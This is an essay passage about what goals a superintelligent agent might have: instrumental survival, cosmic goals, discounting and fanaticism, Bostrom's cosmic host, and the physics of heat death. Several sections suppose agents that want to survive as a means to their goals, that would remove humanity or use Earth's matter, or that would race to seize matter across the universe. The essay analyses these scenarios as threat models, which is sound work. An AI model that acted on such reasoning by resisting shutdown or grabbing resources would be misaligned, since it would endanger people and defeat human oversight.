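He is right that a designed agent doesn't have to value survival for its own sake, but it can still want to survive as a means to its goal, as the chess robot did. The agent with the sliding blocks has to keep running until it has solved the puzzle, and a reward maximiser with a delusion box has a reason to survive indefinitely.

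The other half of the claim is also too strong. Menezes himself says that evolution favours the persistence of a type of organism over that of an individual, and that hunger, loneliness and the desire for status guide human brains. An evolved agent may have such drives without wanting above all to survive. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but its colony benefits. Similarly, an evolved superintelligence might destroy itself to protect its copies.

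The line between design and evolution is not sharp. Menezes accepts that it is unclear how to classify computer programs that people evolve to solve set problems. Developers who switch off idle systems and copy the ones that keep working also apply a kind of selection, even if they designed every system themselves. This selection would favour systems that don't wirehead, or at least ones that keep working while wireheading.

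Finally, Menezes allows that a designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it learns to rewrite its own goal, and thinks this is more likely if the goal is harder to rewrite. He doesn't estimate the probability. An agent that judged the future by its present goal would have a strong reason to avoid starting such a process, because the evolved agents would have their own goals and might compete with it.

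## What could give an agent aims on the scale of the universe

A cosmic goal is one whose achievement depends on the state of the universe over astronomical distances or times, such as preventing heat death. An agent's makers could give it such a goal as a final goal. The agent could also need the rest of the universe to pursue an ordinary final goal that has no upper limit or end date. Or it could reflect on what is worth doing and decide that the fate of the universe matters.

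### Final goals in the language of physics

If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine can have a cosmic final goal simply because someone chose it. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) gave a reason why makers who wanted a precise goal might favor a cosmic one. A chess program has a clear goal because a game has a limited time and setting, but a goal for the entire future of life has no such limits. Strictly, it would have to specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, and physics may not have a well-defined end of time. Words like "good" and "meaningful" come from human evolution, so a superintelligence might find no rigorous definition for them. Tegmark concludes that, of the goals people can now program, only those expressed in physical quantities are sure to stay well defined as a machine becomes more intelligent.

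He lists several quantities that a machine could maximise and that probably have a rigorous definition:

- the fraction of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
- "causal entropy", which stands in for the number of opportunities that remain open in the future
- the machine's own ability to predict the future, as in AIXI
- the computing capacity of the universe
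- the amount of consciousness in the universe, on a theory that equates consciousness with integrated information

Entropy itself, roughly a measure of disorder, is also definable, but a machine that maximised it would try to bring heat death forward.

Tegmark knows of no goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. Maximising consciousness, for example, would favour 10 billion people in unbearable pain over 9 billion happy ones. He also thinks humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. A superintelligence with a well-defined goal could therefore probably achieve more of it by getting rid of us.

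The warning about these particular goals is convincing, but the argument does little to show that machines will have cosmic goals. Most makers would ask for much less than a guarantee that a goal will stay well defined forever, and people pursue vague goals all the time. A goal can also be defined in purely physical terms without being cosmic. An agent that wanted only to keep a room at 20 degrees until Friday would have no interest in other galaxies.

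### A machine that wants to understand the universe

At least one company has announced an aim on this scale. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported that the mission of Elon Musk's new company xAI was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk also presented this as a safety measure because, according to Fox Business' *Musk tells Twitter users xAI will aim to solve mysteries*, he believed that the safest AI would be curious and truth-seeking. His reason, quoted in the design magazine Dezeen, was that "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity". According to CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, he thinks that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity.

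Musk may be right that humanity is more interesting than asteroids, and a curious machine would have some reason not to destroy an irreplaceable source of information before studying it. But a superintelligence would compare humanity with everything it could build from the same matter, not just with bare rock. If it would learn more from a giant telescope or particle accelerator than from a living Earth, building the instrument would serve its goal better. Tegmark's point that humans are not optimal for any well-defined physics problem suggests that some arrangement of the matter would teach it more. The machine would lose little by sparing Earth, which contains very little of the solar system's matter, but a strict maximiser would still use Earth if it gained anything from it.

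A machine that found people interesting could also still treat them badly, just as biologists find laboratory mice interesting and experiment on them. A machine that wanted to understand people might learn most from experiments on them, or might keep detailed records and a few specimens and have no further use for the rest. For Musk's conclusion to follow, the machine would have to care about people's welfare as well as about what it could learn from them.

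### Ordinary goals with no end date

Suppose a chess robot's goal is to win as many games as possible. Nobody gave it a goal about physics, but the heat death of the universe would end its games. Whether this affects what the robot does depends on how much it discounts the future.

Suppose the robot discounts at 1% a year, so each year of delay multiplies the value of a win by 0.99. A win 1,000 years from now then counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of a win today. It would take more than 10⁴³ wins 10,000 years from now to match one win today, so the robot can safely ignore heat death, which is much further off.

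Even enormous stakes count for little if they are far enough in the future and discounted exponentially. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that the matter and energy people could reach by colonising space would support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. At a discount of 1% a year, 10⁵⁸ lives that lie 13,300 years in the future count for less than one life today. A lower rate only postpones the effect. At one part in a million per year, a benefit keeps about 37% of its value after a million years, but after a billion years it shrinks by a factor of more than 10⁴³⁰. Expansion can't offset the discount, because an agent can't travel faster than light. The volume it can reach grows no faster than the cube of its travel time, while discounting shrinks the value of that volume exponentially.

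A robot that doesn't discount future wins at all values a win in a trillion years as highly as a win tomorrow. It can't ignore heat death, which limits the number of games it can ever win. It may have more urgent things to do, such as surviving the next century. But unless it is sure that nothing it does could make a difference, the end of the universe affects the value of its plans.

"Win as many games as possible" is a natural way to state a goal, but it has no end date. Designers could therefore accidentally give a machine an interest in the fate of the universe, just as they could make an agent suicidal by forgetting to set a reward for its death.

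### Limits, deadlines and doubts about success

A robot that only wants to win 1,000 games will have no use for the universe once it has won them. But a goal that has to stay achieved can lead to cosmic aims even when the amount is limited. A reserve manager that wants exactly 500 species to survive forever would still fail when the universe reached heat death. A deadline avoids this problem, because if the manager cares about the species only until 2100, nothing that happens later matters to it.

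Even with a limited goal, the robot might keep working to become more certain that it has succeeded, like Goldstein and Robinson's paperclip machine. But if success has a utility of 1 and the robot is 99.999% sure it has won its 1,000 games, playing a few more in case it miscounted could add at most 0.00001 to its expected utility. If the designers subtract even 0.0001 from its utility for further effort, the robot stops.

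A deadline also removes the motive to keep checking. Suppose the robot has to win its games by the end of this year. Next January it might still be unsure whether it succeeded, but it could no longer change the result, so more certainty would have no value to it. However, it might use a great many resources in December.

Goals can also be easy to satisfy without having a strict limit. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, calls such goals resource-satiable and thinks human values are a fairly good example. Most people would much rather be certain of having one galaxy to use for their goals than take a 1% chance of having a hundred. He suggests it might be technically easier to give a superintelligence a highly resource-satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want. If the training worked, this would remove many reasons for expansion, but the agent might still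 care about heat death, because it could be content with one galaxy and want to keep it forever.

### A tiny chance of preventing heat death

An agent that puts no discount or limit on what it values might devote itself to a cosmic project even if the project was almost certain to fail. If it values all lives equally, it would give up the roughly 8 billion people alive today for one chance in 10⁴⁸ of securing Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives, because the gamble would secure 10 billion lives on average.

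Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly save one person from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might let blissful minds go on existing indefinitely. Wilkinson calls the choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that life might continue forever in a suitable universe. The research has the higher expected value even if the donation has only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making the difference, since infinitely many lives are at stake.

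Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for a more general claim that does not need infinite values. It holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the certain benefit. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, explains that the same reasoning applies to disasters. For any bad outcome, a fanatic thinks a tiny chance of some greater disaster is even worse.

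Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer. Anyone who wants to avoid this must refuse an exchange at some point, however much larger the next prize is, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than the start.

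The simplest objection to fanaticism is that it is too counterintuitive to be true. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value works well over many repeated choices, but a person lives only once. Wilkinson answers that countless agents make moral choices, so the policy may still produce good results for the world as a whole. This answer is weaker for heat death, because within one universe there is no long series of rescue attempts in which a rare success could make up for the failures. There might, however, be other universes whose inhabitants take the same gamble.

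That debate is about what an agent ought to do, but predicting what a machine would do depends more on whether the expected-utility calculation gives an answer at all. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, studied agents that, like AIXI, give some probability to every environment a computer program could simulate. He proved that if such an agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, and a program can find perceptions worth more than any given amount, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find perceptions worth less than any given amount, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

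The proof relies on the fact that a short program can describe an enormous prize. A slightly longer program is somewhat less probable, but the largest prize it can describe may be greater by a much larger factor. The sum for expected utility then contains infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it never settles on a finite number. An agent that tried to follow this sum would have no grounds for preferring to stop heat death over playing chess or doing nothing. The theorem does not cover utility functions that depend on the outside world, like the reserve manager's, but de Blanc thinks the argument might extend to some of them.

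The St Petersburg gamble shows the same problem on a small scale. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. But a half chance of playing and a version with doubled prizes also have infinite expected value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes expected values that distinguish between infinities, so that a half chance of the gamble is worth half as much as the gamble. With such values, an agent could prefer a 2% chance of preventing heat death to a 1% chance, but it would still give up any finite benefit for either one.

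De Blanc thinks the simplest remedy may be a utility function with an upper bound. A machine whose utility can never exceed 1,000, and which can have 10 for certain, will gamble on preventing heat death only if its chance of success is above 1%. But Beckstead and Thomas show that a bound can, strangely, make the best action depend on events far beyond the agent's influence. If the reserve manager counted species everywhere and learned of a thousand living planets in a distant galaxy, it would be nearer its upper bound. It might then take different risks with its own reserve, although nothing in the reserve had changed.

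Other philosophers seek a principled middle position. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney tries to justify maximising expected value in ordinary cases without extending it to minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. His theory relies on stochastic dominance, which rejects an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. When a certain small benefit and a tiny chance of a vast one are compared on their own, neither dominates, so this rule permits either. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism succeed only against less plausible moderate views, and that the others raise problems for fanatics too.

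None of this settles how a superintelligence would behave, because its makers or its training could give it a bounded or an unbounded utility function. But a fanatical agent is less natural than it seems, because a machine with limited computing power has to leave most far-fetched possibilities out of its calculations to work at all. A machine that doesn't leave them out may be unable to rank its options.

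### What a cosmic mind might want after reflection

An agent might also adopt a cosmic goal by thinking about what is worth wanting. The science writer John Horgan compares several guesses about what such an agent would want in Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* Films usually give machines a desire for power, freedom or love. Horgan points out that these are social goals, which would mean little to a machine that already had enough of them or had merged with every other machine into a single mind.

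Three writers have guessed what such a mind would want, and each guess resembles the writer's own work. The novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon imagined that it would be an artist whose works were entire universes. The physicist Dyson guessed that it would be a scientist, although he also said that nobody could hope to answer the question definitively. Horgan, who spent his career writing about the limits of science, thinks it would try to solve the riddle of its own origin, which may be insoluble. He admits that drugs inspired the idea.

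Dyson's guess has the most support beyond his own tastes. He expected the search for knowledge never to end, partly because of Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions unanswered. This suggests that a mind would never run out of questions, though it might not want to answer them. A better reason to expect the search to continue is that knowledge is useful for almost any goal. Tegmark lists a better model of the world among the things that nearly every capable agent has an incentive to acquire. But the reserve manager would want only knowledge that helped its species, and would stop when the resources needed for more research outweighed the benefit. Stapledon's artist has no comparable support, since few goals require an agent to make universes. Horgan's riddle would matter to an agent with other goals only if the answer affected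 those goals, for instance if the agent learned that someone had created it in a simulation and could switch it off.

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Last Question" (1956) is about the heat death of the universe. Over trillions of years, people ask a series of increasingly powerful computers whether the growth of entropy can be reversed, and each replies that it has too little data. After the stars have died and the last human minds have merged with it, the final computer finds the answer and starts a new universe. The story is fiction and gives no evidence that reversal is possible, but it shows a plausible way for a machine to get such an aim, whatever its own preferences. People gave the computer a question with no deadline, and it kept working on it.

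### Bostrom's cosmic host

In a 2024 draft paper written as an outline, Bostrom asks instead what other powerful minds might want from a superintelligence. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or set of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, the operators of a simulation, other superintelligences or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways one could exist. For example, if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many very advanced civilisations.

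The members of a host might share cosmic norms, much as countries share rules about war. They could predict how agents will behave in places they can't reach, and influence those places by rewarding or penalising the agents' interests in places they do control. Bostrom thinks superintelligences would probably recognise the reasons for following such norms and would comply if the reasons were prudential. If the reasons were moral, compliance might depend on whether the superintelligences already cared about morality.

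The prudential reason assumes much less about an agent's values than the guesses about artists and scientists do. A chess robot could follow cosmic norms because it expected to win more games that way. Suppose following a norm means giving up 20 wins, and the robot sees a 10% chance that a host will reward it with 500. Following the norm gains it an expected 50 − 20 = 30 wins. But if the robot thinks a rival host is just as likely to punish the same behaviour by taking away 500, the reward and punishment cancel out, leaving an expected loss of 20 wins. The argument therefore works only if the host's members agree or the agent knows which of them matter. Bostrom accepts that the members might be in open conflict, though he describes several ways in which their values or rules could converge.

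*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique posted online in 2026, divides the argument into five assumptions, each depending on the earlier ones. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some useful sense, be able to coordinate, have stable preferences about the cosmos, give others a reason to comply with those preferences, and be discoverable by a superintelligence. If an agent gave each assumption a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all five would be about 17%. The critique also points out that many advanced civilisations might not want to influence anyone. They might hide from possible enemies, or refuse on ethical grounds to interfere. A rule that exists only because a stronger party can easily impose it would be domination rather than a norm. Others would have a prudential reason to obey it, but perhaps no moral one.

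Bostrom's own values seem to have more influence on what he expects the norms to require. He presumes that a good cosmic citizen would be cooperative, modest and respectful of others' interests. These ideals appeal to humans, and cooperation may well be useful to many kinds of agent, but a host could want something else. He says most civilisations might make the same mistake in building AI and end up with machines that share one goal that requires a lot of resources. A host made up mainly of such machines might prefer that our civilisation make that mistake too.

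Bostrom says that a superintelligence aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. To do so, it would have to care about the host's wishes for their own sake, or expect the host to advance something else it valued in return.

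## Whether heat death can be prevented, and what an agent would do about it

A chess robot that never discounts future wins has a reason to care about heat death, but what it could do depends on physics. Heat death comes from the growth of entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts look the same from outside. A cup of hot coffee in a cool room has lower entropy than the same coffee and room at a single temperature, because there are far more ways to spread heat out than to concentrate it. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls, so the coffee cools and doesn't warm up again by itself.

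Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. An engine can run on heat flowing from a hot cup of coffee to the room, but it stops once the coffee and the room reach the same temperature, even though no energy has disappeared. Life and computers depend on similar differences, such as the one between the hot Sun and cold space, and they use them up.

In *Time without end* (1979), Dyson estimated how long stars, galaxies and black holes would last in a universe that expands forever. The longest-lived stars burn out and cool within about 10¹⁴ years. By about 10¹⁹ years, most stars have drifted out of their galaxies and the rest have fallen into black holes. The black holes slowly evaporate, with the largest taking up to 10¹⁰⁰ years. Dyson assumed that protons never decay. If they do, ordinary matter will eventually turn into radiation.

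An agent might try to prevent heat death, delay it, or get as much done as possible before it comes. Its goal determines which of these is worth attempting. The chess robot gains from any delay that allows more games, but a reserve manager that values only species that survive forever gains nothing from a delay, even one of 10⁵⁰ years.

### Endless thought on finite energy

Dyson argued that thought could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on a mind's structure rather than its material, and that a colder copy of a mind would have the same experiences more slowly. At half the temperature, a mind would think at half the speed and use half the energy per thought, so it would need a quarter of the power.

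Slowing down is not enough, because below a certain temperature a mind would produce waste heat faster than it could radiate it. The power it uses falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate for a growing fraction of the time, while its radiator kept working.

In Dyson's example, the total amount of thought grows with the fourth root of time. Suppose we divide the future into stages, each lasting until the universe is 16 times as old as it was when the stage began. Each stage contains twice as much thought as the one before but uses only about 71% as much energy. So the total amount of thought has no limit, while all the stages together use about 3.4 times as much energy as the first. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on roughly the energy that the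 Sun radiates in a few hours.

The universe would still run down under this plan, but the mind would never have a last thought. For a chess robot, that would be as good as preventing heat death. It wouldn't help the reserve manager, because frogs and orchids can't survive at a billionth of a degree above absolute zero by living more slowly.

### The minimum temperature

Astronomers discovered in the late 1990s that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They call the unknown cause dark energy. In the simplest theory, it is a cosmological constant, which means its density never changes.

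Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) showed that a cosmological constant would make Dyson's plan fail. The constant accelerates the universe's expansion, which creates a horizon. An agent can never reach anything beyond this horizon, so the agent's supply of energy is finite. The horizon also fills space with very faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 10⁻³⁰ K. An agent could get colder than this only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than the cooling saved. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so the agent can have only a finite number of thoughts.

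Landauer's bound gives the minimum cost of erasing one bit of information:

E ≥ kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 2.7 K, the present temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, erasing a bit costs at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. At 10⁻³⁰ K it costs at least 9.6 × 10⁻⁵⁴ joules. An agent that turned the whole mass of the Earth into energy could pay for about 6 × 10⁹⁴ erasures at the lower temperature, which is an enormous number but still a limit.

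A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards to clear them. But a computer with a finite memory has to erase something to take in new information or correct errors. Krauss and Starkman say that without erasures it could only shuffle the same data forever, which they would not call life. An agent with an unusual goal might be content to do that, but errors would still build up.

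They also argue that Dyson's plan fails in any universe that expands forever, even if dark energy fades away. An agent can collect only a finite amount of matter, and a hibernating mind needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy and will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Spare clocks would delay this, but no finite number could rule it out. This broader argument requires more assumptions than the one about the horizon, including that a mind is a finite physical computer. Even on their pessimistic view, civilisations might last between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ years.

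### Collecting stars before they are out of reach

If dark energy is constant, an agent has a limited time to collect fuel. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a set of galaxies that gravity holds together. Within about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will carry every star outside the group beyond reach.

Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, calculated how many of these stars an advanced civilisation could save. The civilisation would surround each star with energy collectors and use the star's energy to propel it home. Reflecting the light in one direction would produce far too little thrust, so the civilisation would have to eject part of the star's mass as propellant. Under ideal conditions, a star like the Sun would reach about 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years.

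The best stars to collect have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Many heavier stars would burn out on the way, and lighter ones give off too little energy to outrun the expansion of the universe. A civilisation that set out now and travelled at up to 10% of the speed of light could collect suitable stars from as far as about 160 million light-years away. Hooper estimates that in 30 billion years it would have several thousand times as much starlight as if it had collected none. This assumes that nearly all of each star's energy output goes into moving it, and Hooper doesn't explain how a civilisation would do that.

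*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) makes a similar estimate for all kinds of matter. A civilisation that spread at nearly the speed of light could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster, but it would use up more than 90% of the reachable mass to move the rest. If it couldn't use thin gas and dark matter as fuel, it would collect about a hundredth as much.

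### Changing the universe or making another

Collecting stars gives an agent more resources to use before heat death but does not prevent it. An agent might try to prevent it by altering dark energy, but Sandberg and colleagues think this is probably impossible. Any change would start in one place and probably spread no faster than light, so it would never reach the whole universe. Dark energy also makes up about 68% of the universe's mass and energy, so even a slight change might release enough energy to destroy the agent.

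Life might influence the expansion less directly. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) models civilisations that spread across the universe and turn much of its matter into radiation. It concludes that they could significantly affect how the universe evolves on the largest scales, if the necessary technology is practical. This effect would still fall far short of preventing heat death.

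Creating a new universe is pure conjecture. Krauss and Starkman mention that wormholes, black holes or colliding monopoles (hypothetical particles) might produce "baby universes", but call this vastly more speculative than the rest of their paper. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) also considers whether intelligent beings could escape their fate by creating universes. Even if this is possible, nobody knows whether the creators could enter the new universe, send information into it, or even find out that it existed.

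An agent that wanted conscious beings to exist somewhere might still think the attempt was worthwhile. The chess robot would gain nothing unless it could send itself, or something that shared its goal, into the new universe.

### The aestivation hypothesis

Sandberg and colleagues were mainly trying to explain the Fermi paradox. They suggested that advanced civilisations may already exist and be waiting for the universe to get colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

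The argument assumes that more computation would help with nearly any goal, a form of instrumental convergence. Landauer's bound implies that a joule of energy can erase more bits in colder surroundings. The radiation left over from the Big Bang cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below the minimum temperature set by the cosmic horizon. Since that minimum is about 10³⁰ times lower than today's temperature, a civilisation that waits could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy. The energy in the Earth's mass could then power more computation than the energy in the whole observable universe could now. So an early civilisation would expand, take control of plenty of matter, and stay dormant until the universe had cooled.

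They accept that the real gain would be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, for example, further cooling no longer makes stored information more reliable. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when a joule will support about 270 million times as much computation as it does today.

Waiting also makes sense only for an agent that barely discounts the future. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is equivalent to growth of about one part in 20 billion per year, so an agent with a higher discount rate should start computing now. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation able to pause itself would not experience the wait, so it might have no reason to discount it.

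Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the physics. Landauer's bound gives the minimum energy needed to erase information if the agent sends its waste entropy into surroundings at temperature T. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that these surroundings must be the radiation that fills space. But an agent can send entropy into anything that is not yet in equilibrium, which includes much of today's universe.

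Suppose an agent has two identical blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and each needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. It runs an engine on the heat flowing between them and uses the work to erase bits, putting the entropy from the bits into the colder block. The process ends when both blocks are at 250 K. Their total entropy has then risen by 1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)), or about 446 joules per kelvin, which is enough for almost 5 × 10²⁵ erasures. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so it would be the same in a trillion years.

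The scarce resource is therefore negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy is below its maximum. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information, no matter when it is used. Sandberg and colleagues confused a fuel store's energy with its free energy, so they overlooked the entropy that the store could absorb.

Bennett and colleagues agree that an agent would benefit from waiting once it had taken control of all accessible matter and used up every difference within it. The only difference left would be between the matter and the colder radiation outside. If the matter is at 10 K, the agent can perform about 700 times as many erasures by using this difference when space is at 0.01 K instead of 2.7 K. But until the agent runs out of new matter, it can build boxes to trap some of the radiation, and use the trapped radiation to absorb entropy too. The cooling of space therefore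 gives it an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

They warn that both sides of the argument rely on simple models and that a realistic account of the expanding universe might change the result. Still, their objection to sleeping now is convincing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have also objected to the opportunity cost of waiting, and suggests that a rational civilisation could do most of its computing in efficient places near home and still send cheap probes to nearby stars.

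The aestivation hypothesis, a forecast of how very advanced agents would behave, failed because of a mistake about physics. Even if its assumption about their goals is entirely right, the agents would have no reason to sleep yet. A superintelligence would presumably not make that mistake, so an observer who knew its goal exactly but got the physics wrong could still mispredict its actions. The mistake does not affect the prediction that the agents would first take control of a great deal of matter, because that prediction does not depend on what they do with the matter afterwards.

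### Whether dark energy is constant

Hooper's deadline and the minimum temperature both depend on dark energy staying roughly constant, which recent measurements have raised doubts about. Many of these measurements come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Its main survey began in May 2021 and will run for eight years, according to *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026).

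DESI traces the history of the universe's expansion by using an unusually common distance between galaxies as a ruler. This distance is now about 500 million light-years, and its apparent size at different points in the past shows how fast the universe was expanding. In March 2025, the DESI team published results from its first three years, based on nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of distant galaxies).

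Physicists measure how badly data fit a theory in sigmas, and usually require 5 before they claim a discovery. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that the DESI data alone differ from what constant dark energy would produce by 2.3 sigma. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that adding measurements of the radiation from the Big Bang raises this to 3.1. Adding data on exploding stars as well gives 2.8 to 4.2, depending on the catalogue. If dark energy is constant, chance alone would produce a mismatch of at least 2.8 sigma about once in 200 tries, and at least 4.2 about once in 37,000.

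The catalogues' differences call for caution because an error in measuring the brightness of the explosions could look like a change in dark energy. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, describes the mismatch as mild and works out how accurate the brightness measurements must be to support a claim of change. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

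The question remains open. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported in November that the final results of another galaxy survey, a 20-year project, also don't quite fit the leading theory. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans said she was very convinced the universe may be expanding differently than expected. An analysis of all 47 million objects from DESI's first five years should appear in 2027.

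Even if dark energy is changing, we can't predict how the universe will end by extending the trend. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes one future in which dark energy fades almost to zero but stays positive, so expansion never stops, and another in which its density becomes negative and the universe eventually collapses in a Big Crunch.

Researchers have fitted several models to the data, and these predict very different endings for the universe. The best-fitting model in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) ends in a Big Crunch in about 20 billion years. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) found a 93.8% preference, within one particular model, for a transition that may lead to collapse. This figure is not the probability that the universe will collapse. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) predicts a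 "Big Stall" in which expansion stops. Schilling calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) says that astronomers don't yet know enough about dark energy to settle the matter.

A Big Crunch in 20 billion years would make most plans for heat death useless, because space would eventually heat up instead of cooling. An agent that had gone to sleep for a trillion years would never wake up. Dyson calculated that a mind in a collapsing universe would need infinite energy for a finite amount of thought. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes the physicist Frank Tipler's opposing view that a civilisation could steer the collapse and get enough energy from it to experience endless time. Dyson also wondered whether intelligent beings could break open a collapsing universe so that part of it expanded forever, but he did not know.

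If dark energy instead faded completely, the minimum temperature could disappear too. This would remove Krauss and Starkman's strongest objection to Dyson's plan, though the problems with alarm clocks and finite memory would remain.

### What an agent would do first

An agent that wanted to get as much done as possible would have a reason to secure nearby matter in any of these futures, because it could use the matter for fuel, information storage, and replacement parts. The benefit of moving distant stars closer is less certain. It makes sense if expansion would otherwise carry them away, but in a universe that is going to collapse, the agent might spend energy moving stars that would have come closer anyway.

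Limiting waste is also sensible in most models, but what counts as waste depends on the agent's technology. In a LessWrong post, SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues that even a machine told to make humanity last as long as possible would remove some of the Sun's mass to make it burn more slowly. By the post's formulas, halving a star's mass makes it about 11 times dimmer and lets it last almost six times as long. Dimming the Sun that much would freeze the Earth, so people would have to move or be replaced. The post is a weak source with errors, such as the claim that the radiation from the Big Bang is slowly warming.

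Its conclusion also does not apply to every agent. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass in its lifetime. An agent that could turn mass into energy more efficiently than fusion does, perhaps using black holes, would therefore lose very little by letting the Sun shine, though one limited to fusion would lose much more. The post adds that such a machine would want fewer people because they use so much energy. But by its own estimate they use about 10¹³ watts, roughly one part in 40 trillion of the Sun's output, and only a strict maximiser would care about saving so little.

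The agent would also have time to prepare. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the horizon is about 18 billion light-years away. An agent that travels at nearly the speed of light and sets out a year late reaches about one light-year less far in every direction, so it loses about one part in six billion of the volume it could have reached. If it sets out a thousand years late, it loses about one part in six million. That delay would be worthwhile if the extra preparation raised the agent's chance of success by even one in a million.

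The agent could use some of that time to measure dark energy better before using resources to move distant stars. Hibernating for long periods, waiting for the universe to cool and creating new universes all depend on unsettled physics, and the agent could put off deciding about them for billions of years. The main reason to hurry would be competition, because civilisations that start expanding earlier can claim more of the universe. An agent that expected rivals might lose far more to them by waiting than it would lose to the retreat of the galaxies.

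## Why a smarter agent's actions are harder to predict than its results

An observer could know a superintelligence's exact goal and understand the physics correctly, yet be unable to predict its next action, because it may find a better plan than any the observer can think of. The observer may still have good reason to be confident about the result. Similarly, a chess player facing a much stronger opponent can expect to lose without being able to predict the opponent's moves.

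### From science fiction to chess

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge first met the problem when writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him on a sequel he never wrote to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell told him that he couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else. A writer can't give a character better plans than the writer can devise. Spending a month on a decision the character makes in a second helps only a little.

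Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future", because machines more intelligent than humans would soon make events unknowable. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, which involves more than added speed. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach human insights.

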